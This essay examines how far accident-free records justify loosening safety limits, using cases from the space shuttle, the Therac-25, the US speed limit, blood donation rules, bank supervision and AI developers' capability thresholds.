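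People often draw too much from short records. The US space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *System Effects*, the official investigation found that this record had reinforced managers' belief that the shuttle was ready for routine operation. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigators' report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The record was therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'.

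Other rockets provided better evidence. Solid-fuel rockets, the kind that boosted the shuttle, had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. A thousand trips along the same dry road are much weaker evidence than a thousand varied trips, and they are no guide to driving on ice.

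### The limit may be why nobody got hurt

Even a very long accident-free record measures only the risk with the limit in force. To decide whether to relax the limit, the regulator needs to know the risk without it.

Imagine a factory press that malfunctions dangerously once in every 1,000 cycles. A guard stops 99% of these malfunctions before they hurt anyone, so an injury occurs only once in 100,000 cycles. Over 10,000 cycles, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets hurt. If nobody does, the owner could correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that injuries occur in fewer than 0.03% of cycles. But if the owner removed the guard because of this record, the next 10,000 cycles would injure about ten people.

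The owner could allow for the guard by multiplying the bound by 100. The clean record is then compatible with a malfunction in up to 3% of cycles, which is not reassuring. To rule out a malfunction rate of 1 in 1,000, the owner would need about 300,000 cycles without an injury. This calculation requires knowing what share of malfunctions the guard stops. If it stops 99.9% rather than 99%, the owner would need about 3 million cycles.

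Counting how often the guard trips would be much better. In 10,000 cycles it would probably trip about ten times, which would reveal the danger without injuring anyone. If a reliable guard never tripped in 10,000 cycles, that would be good evidence that the press rarely malfunctions.

A guard's log can be hard to interpret, however. If an automatic monitor makes a self-driving car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that researchers have to use data recorded before the car braked to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. They can replay a simulated journey with and without the monitor, or model how the car and other road users would have continued. Both methods depend on a realistic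 model. Assessors can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if the log records only that the monitor made a mistake and not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger.

Some safety limits produce no record to examine. A ban on a product, for example, prevents people from using it, so nobody can count the accidents they would have had.

### The Therac-25

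The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were adapted from machines that hospitals had used without computers, and they kept the original hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state. Nancy Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL decided to rely on the Therac-25's computer for many of these checks and did not duplicate all the interlocks. It also reused some of the earlier machines' software.

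AECL then relied partly on past use to argue that the software was safe. Its March 1983 safety analysis assumed that extensive testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong treatment mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. Demonstrating a rate that low from operation alone would take about 750 million trials without such an error.

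A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software did not handle the change properly, and the machine fired a concentrated beam. The patient should have received 1.8 grays but may have received 165 to 250 grays in a small area. He died five months later. A second patient died after the same thing happened in April.

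The hospital's physicist and the operator found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription very quickly. The operator had become faster with practice, which was enough to raise the risk without any change to the machine or the rules. The hospital's clean record therefore came partly from a period when she was less likely to trigger the fault.

The older Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students used it, then not at all for months. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how, after the Tyler accidents, a physicist there traced the problem to students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. The blown fuses had been evidence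 of a dangerous fault for years, but nobody recognised it because no patient was hurt.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software alone. Tens of thousands of safe treatments showed that the Therac-25's software rarely failed, but they did not show what would happen when it did, which depended on interlocks that AECL had left out.

### How a clean record can lower the standard

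An organisation can also loosen a limit gradually without deciding to. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to erode. When hot gas began to erode them, engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and launched again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and the level already accepted became the standard for judging the next flight.

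Vaughan explains why the engineers found this reasonable. A flight with little or no erosion often followed one with bad erosion, which suggested they had fixed the problem. Unusually severe damage seemed to come from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, and managers believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the rules. Before Challenger's last launch, some engineers warned about the cold weather but lacked the data to convince managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA later came to accept damage from insulating foam in much the same way, until foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

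Feynman found that NASA had also changed what counted as a failure. Engineers originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA later set the time limit for certain blades at 1,375 seconds, the point at which engineers had found a crack. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and that by this definition no engine had ever failed.

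Suppose an organisation loosens a rule five times, each change doubles the risk of an accident, and it carries out ten operations at each of the six risk levels. If the risk starts at 0.1% per operation, it ends at 3.2%, but there is still a 53% chance of completing all sixty operations without an accident. The organisation may then believe that its changes were harmless, even though they raised the risk 32-fold.

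The solution is to compare each change with the original standard and measure the protections directly. Denney and Pai (2024) propose this in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* for aircraft that steer themselves on the ground. They would track how often each protective system fails and use the results to update the estimated risk of leaving the runway. Before an accident happened, managers could then see that a protection had weakened. They might also find that they could safely relax some protections, but they would have to show this rather than infer it from the absence of accidents.

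### Extending operation as evidence accumulates

A short accident-free record may justify relaxing a safety limit slightly, and further operation without accidents may then justify relaxing it more. AI developers sometimes release models in stages for this reason. Engineers have worked out how quickly limits can be relaxed in this way.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to draw conclusions from an accident-free record. Ordinary Bayesian methods require assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they usually can't justify those probabilities. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that assessors can defend, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

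Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. Suppose that before road tests begin, assessors are 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car is only just more dangerous than human drivers, because that danger would be the hardest to detect. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. They have to grow by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors start out only 10% confident, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

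The first figure is far below RAND's 275 million, but only because the assessors started out confident. That confidence needs its own evidence, such as thorough checks of a simple backup system that can stop the car.

An estimate of risk also has to allow for the possibility that the safety checks were wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as an example. Lorenzo Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% crash once in 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because the model might be one of the bad ones. After 500 flights without a crash, the risk would fall to about 1 in 135,000, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed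 by then. Short records can therefore expose very dangerous systems, even though they can't show that a system is extremely safe.

A related idea is to seek confidence only for the next period of operation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, but its manufacturer may complete only about a thousand before certification. These can't justify confidence in the type's whole lifetime, but they may justify it for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months go well, they support the next six months with a larger fleet. Engineers call this "bootstrapping". The chance of getting through n flights without a software failure is

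F + (1 − F) × (1 − q)^n

where F is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q is the chance of failure on each flight if it does have one. However many flights there are, the result never falls below F.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far ahead a clean record can justify confidence. They again assume the least favourable value of q. If q were very high, the system would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, the system would probably survive the next period too. The worst value is in between, where a faulty system has probably not failed yet but probably will soon. The table shows how confident assessors must be at the start that the system has no dangerous faults for there to be at least a 95% chance of no accident in the next period.

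| Length of next period, relative to past operation | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| The same | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

An accident-free record adds a lot to our confidence that a short period ahead will also be free of accidents. If the period ahead is 100 times as long as the record, almost all the confidence has to come from the original safety checks.

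These periods measure total operation across the fleet, so a growing fleet uses them up faster. With 92% initial confidence, one clean year supports another five years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about 1.45 years if vehicles have been added at a constant rate from the start and continue to be. Bishop and colleagues describe a trial in which five vehicles operate for two years, after which a factory adds ten vehicles a month. The period of justified confidence falls to 10 months when production starts. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

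The method works only if the vehicles and the way people use them stay the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence gained. There must also be a realistic chance that the system has no dangerous faults. This may be plausible for a slow truck with a simple emergency brake in a closed mine, but not for a car in city traffic.

### Using a record under new conditions

Loosening a limit usually changes how people use a system, so assessors need to know how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and wants to operate in another. If the company is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for its cars, the whole record carries over and it needs no further tests. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if it is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million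 more.

That last figure is more than twice the 69 million miles needed in the first city, because the company had strong evidence about its cars' safety there before testing began but has only a weaker comparison for the second city. A longer record in the first city can even increase the number of miles needed in the second, since extraordinarily good results make it more plausible that the first city is unusually easy for the cars.

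*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to an unchanged car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer traffic situations without a failure, confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 situations is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter situations raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would, and adding more winter situations makes little further difference.

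These results are useful when a change probably makes conditions easier. Most relaxations make them harder, because they allow higher speeds, larger doses or riskier users. The results depend on the assumption that the new conditions are no worse, which the regulator then has to establish, so a clean record under the old limit may be very weak evidence that the new one is safe.

### Widening the limits from measured margins

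If engineers can measure how close each trial comes to danger, they don't have to wait for accidents. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses such measurements to search for the best setting of a system while trying never to test an unsafe one. It starts from settings already known to be safe. After each test, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of how safe each setting is. It then permits a new setting y if, for some setting x that it already permits,

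l(x) − L × d(x, y) ≥ h

where l(x) is the lower estimate for x, d(x, y) is the distance between the two settings, L is the fastest rate at which safety can fall with distance, and h is the minimum acceptable level of safety.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle must always stop at least 1 metre short of an obstacle. Engineers assume that each extra kilometre per hour reduces this gap by at most 0.5 metres. Tests at 10 km/h show with high confidence that the vehicle stops at least 3 metres short. The algorithm can therefore permit speeds up to 14 km/h, since 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If tests at 14 km/h show a gap of at least 2 metres, it can permit 16 km/h. If the gap at 16 km/h is at least 1.2 metres, the next limit is only 16.4 km/h. The steps get smaller as the gap approaches the 1-metre minimum.

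SafeOpt chooses tests that could reveal a better setting or expand the permitted range. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if its assumptions about how safety varies are correct. If the tyres suddenly lose their grip above 15 km/h, the gap could shrink much faster than 0.5 metres per km/h, and the algorithm could permit a dangerous speed. The method is therefore best for hazards that increase smoothly and people can measure before anyone gets hurt.

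### Proofs and weaker specifications

For some systems, engineers can prove mathematically that certain accidents won't happen if their assumptions about the world are true. Such a proof seems to avoid the problem of short records, and it makes one kind of relaxation easy. A system that meets a strict specification also meets a weaker one under the same assumptions. If engineers have proved that a warehouse vehicle always stays at least 2 metres from people, it also always stays at least 1 metre away, so changing the rule from 2 metres to 1 makes this vehicle no more dangerous.

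The danger comes when someone builds or trains a new vehicle to meet the weaker rule, because it will probably take shorter routes that pass closer to people. The engineers may prove that it always stays 1 metre away, but their proof might depend on its sensors locating a person to within 10 centimetres. If the sensors were tested only at distances above 2 metres, nobody knows whether they are that accurate at 1.2 metres, so the vehicle could hit someone even if the proof has no errors.

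Denney and Pai describe a similar problem with their self-steering aircraft. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, an operator might let them stray further from the centre line or wait longer before switching off a faulty control system. The aircraft could then enter states that the original safety argument had ruled out, and the operator might not notice the extra risk during a period without accidents.

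Before relying on a looser limit, engineers should test their assumptions in the situations it newly allows. They can also make the system return to the old limit whenever it detects that one of those assumptions no longer holds.

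## What past cases show: false alarms counted, and what followed loosening

A regulator with little evidence about one hazard can look at what happened with others. There is some reason to doubt the present alarm if most past alarms proved false, and some reason to keep the limit if loosening limits usually led to injuries. People have used history to argue for both conclusions.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

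In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings that later proved right. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) lists 88 cases that someone had described as an overreaction, found by searching the literature and interviewing experts.

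Most of the list came from a few books and reports, some of which used a loose definition of a false alarm. For example, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* included scares in which people had exaggerated a very small risk. Hansen and colleagues applied their own stricter definition of a regulatory false positive, which required "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was absent.

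To judge this, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for articles in scientific journals. If the experts disagreed, they usually rejected the case, unless most scientists accepted an explanation for the disagreement. Hansen and Tickner list the verdicts in their 2013 study, which add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
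|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics overlooked other dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created a competing risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The count covered only mistaken regulations, so it excluded the MMR vaccine scare. That alarm was false, since large studies found no association between the vaccine and autism, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout.

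Two of the four accepted cases were precautions other than safety limits. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after 12 soldiers fell ill at an army base. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disease more often than others. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a plant disease to ruin much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before.

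The remaining cases are saccharin and food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated below a certain dose was safe, and the FDA then examined more than 400 animal studies. It considered only five good enough to support safety on their own. Hansen and Tickner accept irradiation as a false alarm only for consumers, because they found no similar evidence about the workers who irradiate the food.

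### What the share depends on

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Four cases out of 88 is about 5%. But most of the other 84 were not successes for precaution, and the share changes a great deal depending on which of them are included:

| Way of counting | False positives | Cases included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
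| All alleged cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Without the alarms that nobody regulated | 4 | 77 | 5% |
| Only cases judged real or false | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| The same, with undecided cases counted as real | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| The same, with undecided cases counted as false | 36 | 64 | 56% |

The last row is an extreme, because the 32 undecided cases are unlikely to all be false positives. Some also involved little regulation. For mobile phones, for example, many expert bodies advised only caution and more research. But it is equally unlikely that none of the 32 will prove false. If each had an even chance, we would expect 20 false positives among the 64 cases, or 31%.

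The method also tends to keep doubtful cases out of the "false positive" category. A case counts as undecided if scientists are 60% confident that there is no risk, or if expert bodies still disagree. This is a sensible way to find clear examples of needless regulation, but it can't show how common needless regulation is.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, they sometimes treated a reported statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value. In one case they took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. If Cox were right about 7 of the 28 "real" risks, the share of false positives among settled cases would rise from 12.5% to 16%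 if those seven are undecided, or to 34% if they are all false.

Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that judging the evidence is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They remained confident that genuine false positives were few, and said they had tried to make their method clear enough for others to repeat. However, their table gives only a short label for each case, and they refer readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the reasoning.

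Later writers have overstated the result. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, summarise it as showing that all but four cases were real risks or undecided, but another 24 were neither.

A bigger problem is that the 88 cases are all complaints about regulation, so they can't be used to estimate how often regulations in general are justified. Critics presumably chose the cases they found most persuasive, which would make false positives look more common than they are. But the list also misses some false positives, because critics are unlikely to write about a pointless rule that annoys only a few small firms. No one knows which effect is larger.

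Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, the cases in which authorities wrongly failed to act. But they are comparing two hand-picked lists. The agency's 2001 collection was not a random sample of regulators' decisions, so it can't show how common false negatives are either.

A different starting list gives a very different result. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, using a list another researcher had compiled. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not, so 42% were false. Mazur counted warnings rather than regulations, and the list favoured issues that had caused a public argument. He found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific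 institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. This finding is more useful to a regulator than the overall percentage, because a regulator can check where a new alarm came from.

A better estimate would need a random sample of all restrictions regulators adopted in some period, judged by people with no stake in the answer. Even then, many cases would remain undecided.

### The end of the national speed limit

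To see what happens when a government loosens a limit, researchers have to compare the harm before and after, because a count of false alarms doesn't show it. The 1995 repeal of the US national speed limit is one of the best-studied examples.

Congress imposed a speed limit of 55 miles per hour during the oil embargo of 1973 to save fuel. Road deaths fell from 54,052 that year to 45,196 the next, and Congress made the limit permanent. A committee of the National Research Council estimated in 1984 that the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives but adding a billion hours of travel time each year. That is 29 to 57 years of extra travel time for each life saved. The limit became increasingly unpopular. In 1987 Congress let states allow 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and in 1995 it returned control of speed limits to the states.

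The grounds for loosening the 55 mph limit were mainly cost and public pressure. Some opponents also argued that the danger was smaller than claimed. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit*, from the 1980s, called the link between the limit and the fall in deaths illusory, because deaths per mile kept falling even as drivers sped up again. But deaths per mile can fall for other reasons, such as safer cars, and might have fallen faster if drivers had not sped up.

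The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *The Effect of Increased Speed Limits in the Post-NMSL Era* (1998) compared states that raised their limits by early 1996, states that did so later that year, and states that did not. It used the trend from 1991 onwards to estimate how many people would have died on each group's interstates in 1996 without the change. States that raised their limits had about 350 more deaths than expected, an increase of 9%. Deaths in the other states were in line with the earlier trend, so a nationwide cause such as the weather or the economy is unlikely to explain the increase.

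The evidence from one year was still limited. The increase was statistically significant only in the 11 states that had acted early. Ten states sent in their own studies, and only California's found a consistent rise in crashes. The agency also lacked full data on how far people had driven. If higher limits attracted traffic from smaller roads, some of the extra interstate deaths might have happened elsewhere anyway. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics published a critique of the use of yearly totals and a fixed trend in a very similar government analysis.

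Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, used 25 years of data from every state to estimate how deaths per mile varied with a state's highest speed limit. The estimates allow for the general trend, changes in unemployment, the share of young people and seat belt use. Farmer works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. On interstates and other freeways, each 5 mph increase in the highest limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile (95% interval 5.5% to 11.5%). At that rate, raising the limit from 65 to 75 mph would mean about 18% more. On other roads, each 5 mph increase was associated with 2.8% more deaths per mile (0.9% to 4.7%).

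Farmer calculates that higher limits caused 36,760 deaths from 1993 to 2017, or 3.8% of all US road deaths. The estimate of 13,638 deaths on interstates and freeways is more reliable than the estimate for other roads, which makes up nearly two thirds of the total. In Maryland Matters' *Tracking the Cost in Lives of Higher Speed Limits*, Farmer called the data for those other roads "a little bit murky" because the researchers didn't know exactly how speed limits had changed there. People who get used to driving fast on interstates may also speed elsewhere, but states that raised their limits may also have differed in ways the model leaves out, such as road improvements and safety campaigns.

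Other researchers disagreed about the effects of the earlier change, in 1987. Chang, Carter and Chen concluded in 1991 that deaths rose only for about a year, while drivers adjusted. Lave and Elias argued in 1994 that the change had saved lives overall, because police could spend less time on interstates and more on dangerous roads. They estimated that the risk of death across all roads fell by 3% to 5%. Lund and Rauch replied that rural interstates account for so few road deaths that a rise there could easily go unnoticed in the total. The explanation about police is plausible, but Farmer found that deaths also rose on other roads in the later period, which doesn't support it.

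Before the repeal, some organisations warned that it would cause 6,400 extra deaths a year, according to Langlotz (1999), an analyst for a drivers' group. Even Farmer's highest figure for any year, 1,934 in 2017, is less than a third of that. The National Motorists Association's *Foundation Study Shows* noted that the national death rate had fallen to record lows, and concluded that the higher limits had done no harm. But the rate was already falling, and might have fallen further without the change.

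States could lower their speed limits again by putting up new signs, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recommended doing so if the data warranted it. Montana, which had dropped its daytime limit in 1995, set one of 75 mph in 1999. But most states raised their limits, and by 2019, 41 had limits of at least 70 mph. They may have weighed the evidence and decided that the time saved was worth the deaths. But the 1995 law also ended their duty to report how many drivers were breaking the speed limit, which removed a source of data just when people needed it.

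### Blood donation by gay and bisexual men

The United States loosened its rules on blood donation in steps over eight years. In 1985 the FDA recommended that blood centres permanently refuse any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. The HIV blood tests that had just become available detected antibodies, which take weeks to appear, so they missed recent infections. Later tests detect the virus itself within about ten days of infection.

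The FDA then made three changes:

- In December 2015 it allowed these men to donate if they had not had sex with a man for 12 months.
- In April 2020 it shortened the period to three months.
- In May 2023 it dropped the special rule and recommended asking every donor the same questions. Anyone who has had anal sex in the past three months, and also had a new partner or more than one partner in that time, has to wait.

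The reasons for each change differed. Better testing made the 2015 change possible, and the FDA also cited an Australian study of millions of donations that found no added risk under a 12-month rule. Campaigners had long called the permanent ban discriminatory. The 2020 change came during a severe blood shortage caused by the pandemic, when turning donors away did more harm. The 2023 rule relied on better information about which behaviour is risky. It loosened the limit for gay men with one steady partner but tightened it for some heterosexual donors.

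Before the first change took effect, the government set up a monitoring system that covers more than half of the US blood supply. Eduard Grebe and colleagues used it in 2020 to estimate how often first-time donors were becoming infected with HIV. The rate was about 2.6 infections per 100,000 people a year before the 12-month rule (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 2.9 afterwards (2.0 to 3.9). The difference was not significant.

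By itself, this is a weak null result. A rough calculation from the two intervals shows that the true change could have been anything from a fall of a half to a rise of two thirds. The evidence is still reassuring, mainly because testing had already reduced the risk to about one HIV transmission for every three million units of blood from first-time donors. Even a rise of two thirds would mean only about two more infections in ten million units.

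It is also unclear how much the 12-month rule changed who gave blood. Most sexually active gay men still could not donate, because few of them go a year without sex, and some men had probably ignored the permanent ban. HIV infections may also have been declining for unrelated reasons, such as wider use of preventive drugs. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the three-month rule, and even weaker evidence about those of the 2023 rule, which admits men who are sexually active, so each change needed its own monitoring.

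The FDA could restore any of the earlier rules quickly. It could not undo an infection, but blood centres test every donation, so test results would normally show a rise in infected donors long before many patients were harmed. The drivers' case had no such early warning, because people mainly measured deaths.

### Lighter supervision of mid-sized banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of US banking groups with assets of at least $50 billion. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep stricter rules for groups above $100 billion where it saw a need. The Federal Reserve loosened many of these rules in 2019. Supporters argued mainly that the rules cost mid-sized banks too much. They also said that the failure of one such bank would not endanger the whole financial system, though nobody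 had been able to test that judgement.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had grown from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to take another $100 billion the next day. Together that was about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared that the panic would spread. The episode is evidence against the theory that such a bank could fail safely.

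The Federal Reserve published its own review that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were, and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also concluded that looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision had made supervision less effective. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this.

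The review estimated that under one of the old rules, which would have required the bank to hold more assets it could sell quickly, the bank would have fallen short by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Meeting this requirement would not have covered withdrawals of 85% of deposits, but it might have forced managers to deal with the problem earlier. The review itself said only that stricter standards would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented its failure.

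Other explanations for the bank's failure are that interest rates had risen unusually fast, almost all of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and supervisors did not use powers they still had. Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring. Neither had a holding company, the kind of parent firm to which the Federal Reserve's stricter standards applied, so most of the rules the Fed loosened had never covered them. Most banks that benefited from the looser rules survived. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the changes at the Fed, denied that they were to blame. Quarles had a reputation to defend and Barr had long favoured stricter rules, so neither was a neutral judge.

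One collapse with no comparison group is not enough to estimate how much the relaxation raised the chance of failure. But the case shows that a relaxation can appear safe for years. Interest rates were low for most of the time after 2019, so the first few years hardly tested the new rules. The Federal Reserve could still restore stricter standards for banks of this size, but by the time it had evidence of a problem, the failure had cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion.

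### How much weight past cases deserve

Even at its most extreme, the dispute over the 88 cases changes the evidence needed to loosen a single limit by only about one good study of the hazard. Suppose a regulator knows only that a hazard resembles those on the list, and calls it "real" if it is as large as people feared. The odds that it is real are 28 to 4 if only the settled cases count, and 28 to 36 if all the undecided cases were false alarms. If wrongly loosening the limit would do 99 times as much harm as rightly loosening it would do good, the odds have to fall below 1 to 99. Evidence would have to lower them by a factor of about 690 on the first count and 77 on the second. A study with 95% power that finds nothing lowers the odds by a factor of 19, so the regulator would need three such studies on the first count and two on the second.

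The three relaxations can't show how often loosening does harm either, because researchers mostly study relaxations that were controversial or ended badly. The Federal Reserve reviewed its changes because a bank had collapsed, and probably wouldn't have done so if the bank had survived. A longer list chosen in the same way would have the same fault. The past cases therefore don't show that fears are usually false or that loosening usually does harm.

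Past cases can suggest what to check before loosening a particular limit, such as whether another protection will remain in place. Blood centres kept testing every donation after the FDA let more men donate, so donations still had a second protection. Higher speed limits came with no new protection, and people drove faster. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors were supposed to catch risks that the looser rules allowed, but the Federal Reserve had weakened supervision at the same time.

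## Tests of what an AI model can do: the suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

AI models are too new to have a long history of loosened limits, so developers base their restrictions mainly on tests of what each model can do. Such tests were central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

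### Restricting a model when nobody can rule out danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how one leading developer turns test results into restrictions. It covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For each one, OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company then works through four steps:

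1. It runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, using the best supporting software it has.
2. It compares the scores with levels it chose in advance as warning signs.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies.
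4. OpenAI's leaders decide. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

Tests are often inconclusive when a model is near a threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the model in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the lighter of two sets of safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. That month the company applied the stricter set, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were.

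This follows from the break-even formula when a mistake could be catastrophic. But a classification may then mean only that the testers were unsure.

Doubt about what a model can do can grow even when the model is judged to be below a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). For this reason, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

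Sometimes a precaution proves justified, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It tightened security and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new rules. By September 1, it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This one case can't show how often such precautions are needed.

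### What it takes to lower a classification

Neither company names a test that a model must pass before its classification is lowered. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge from all the evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold after all. Low scores on the automated tests may be enough, although the framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

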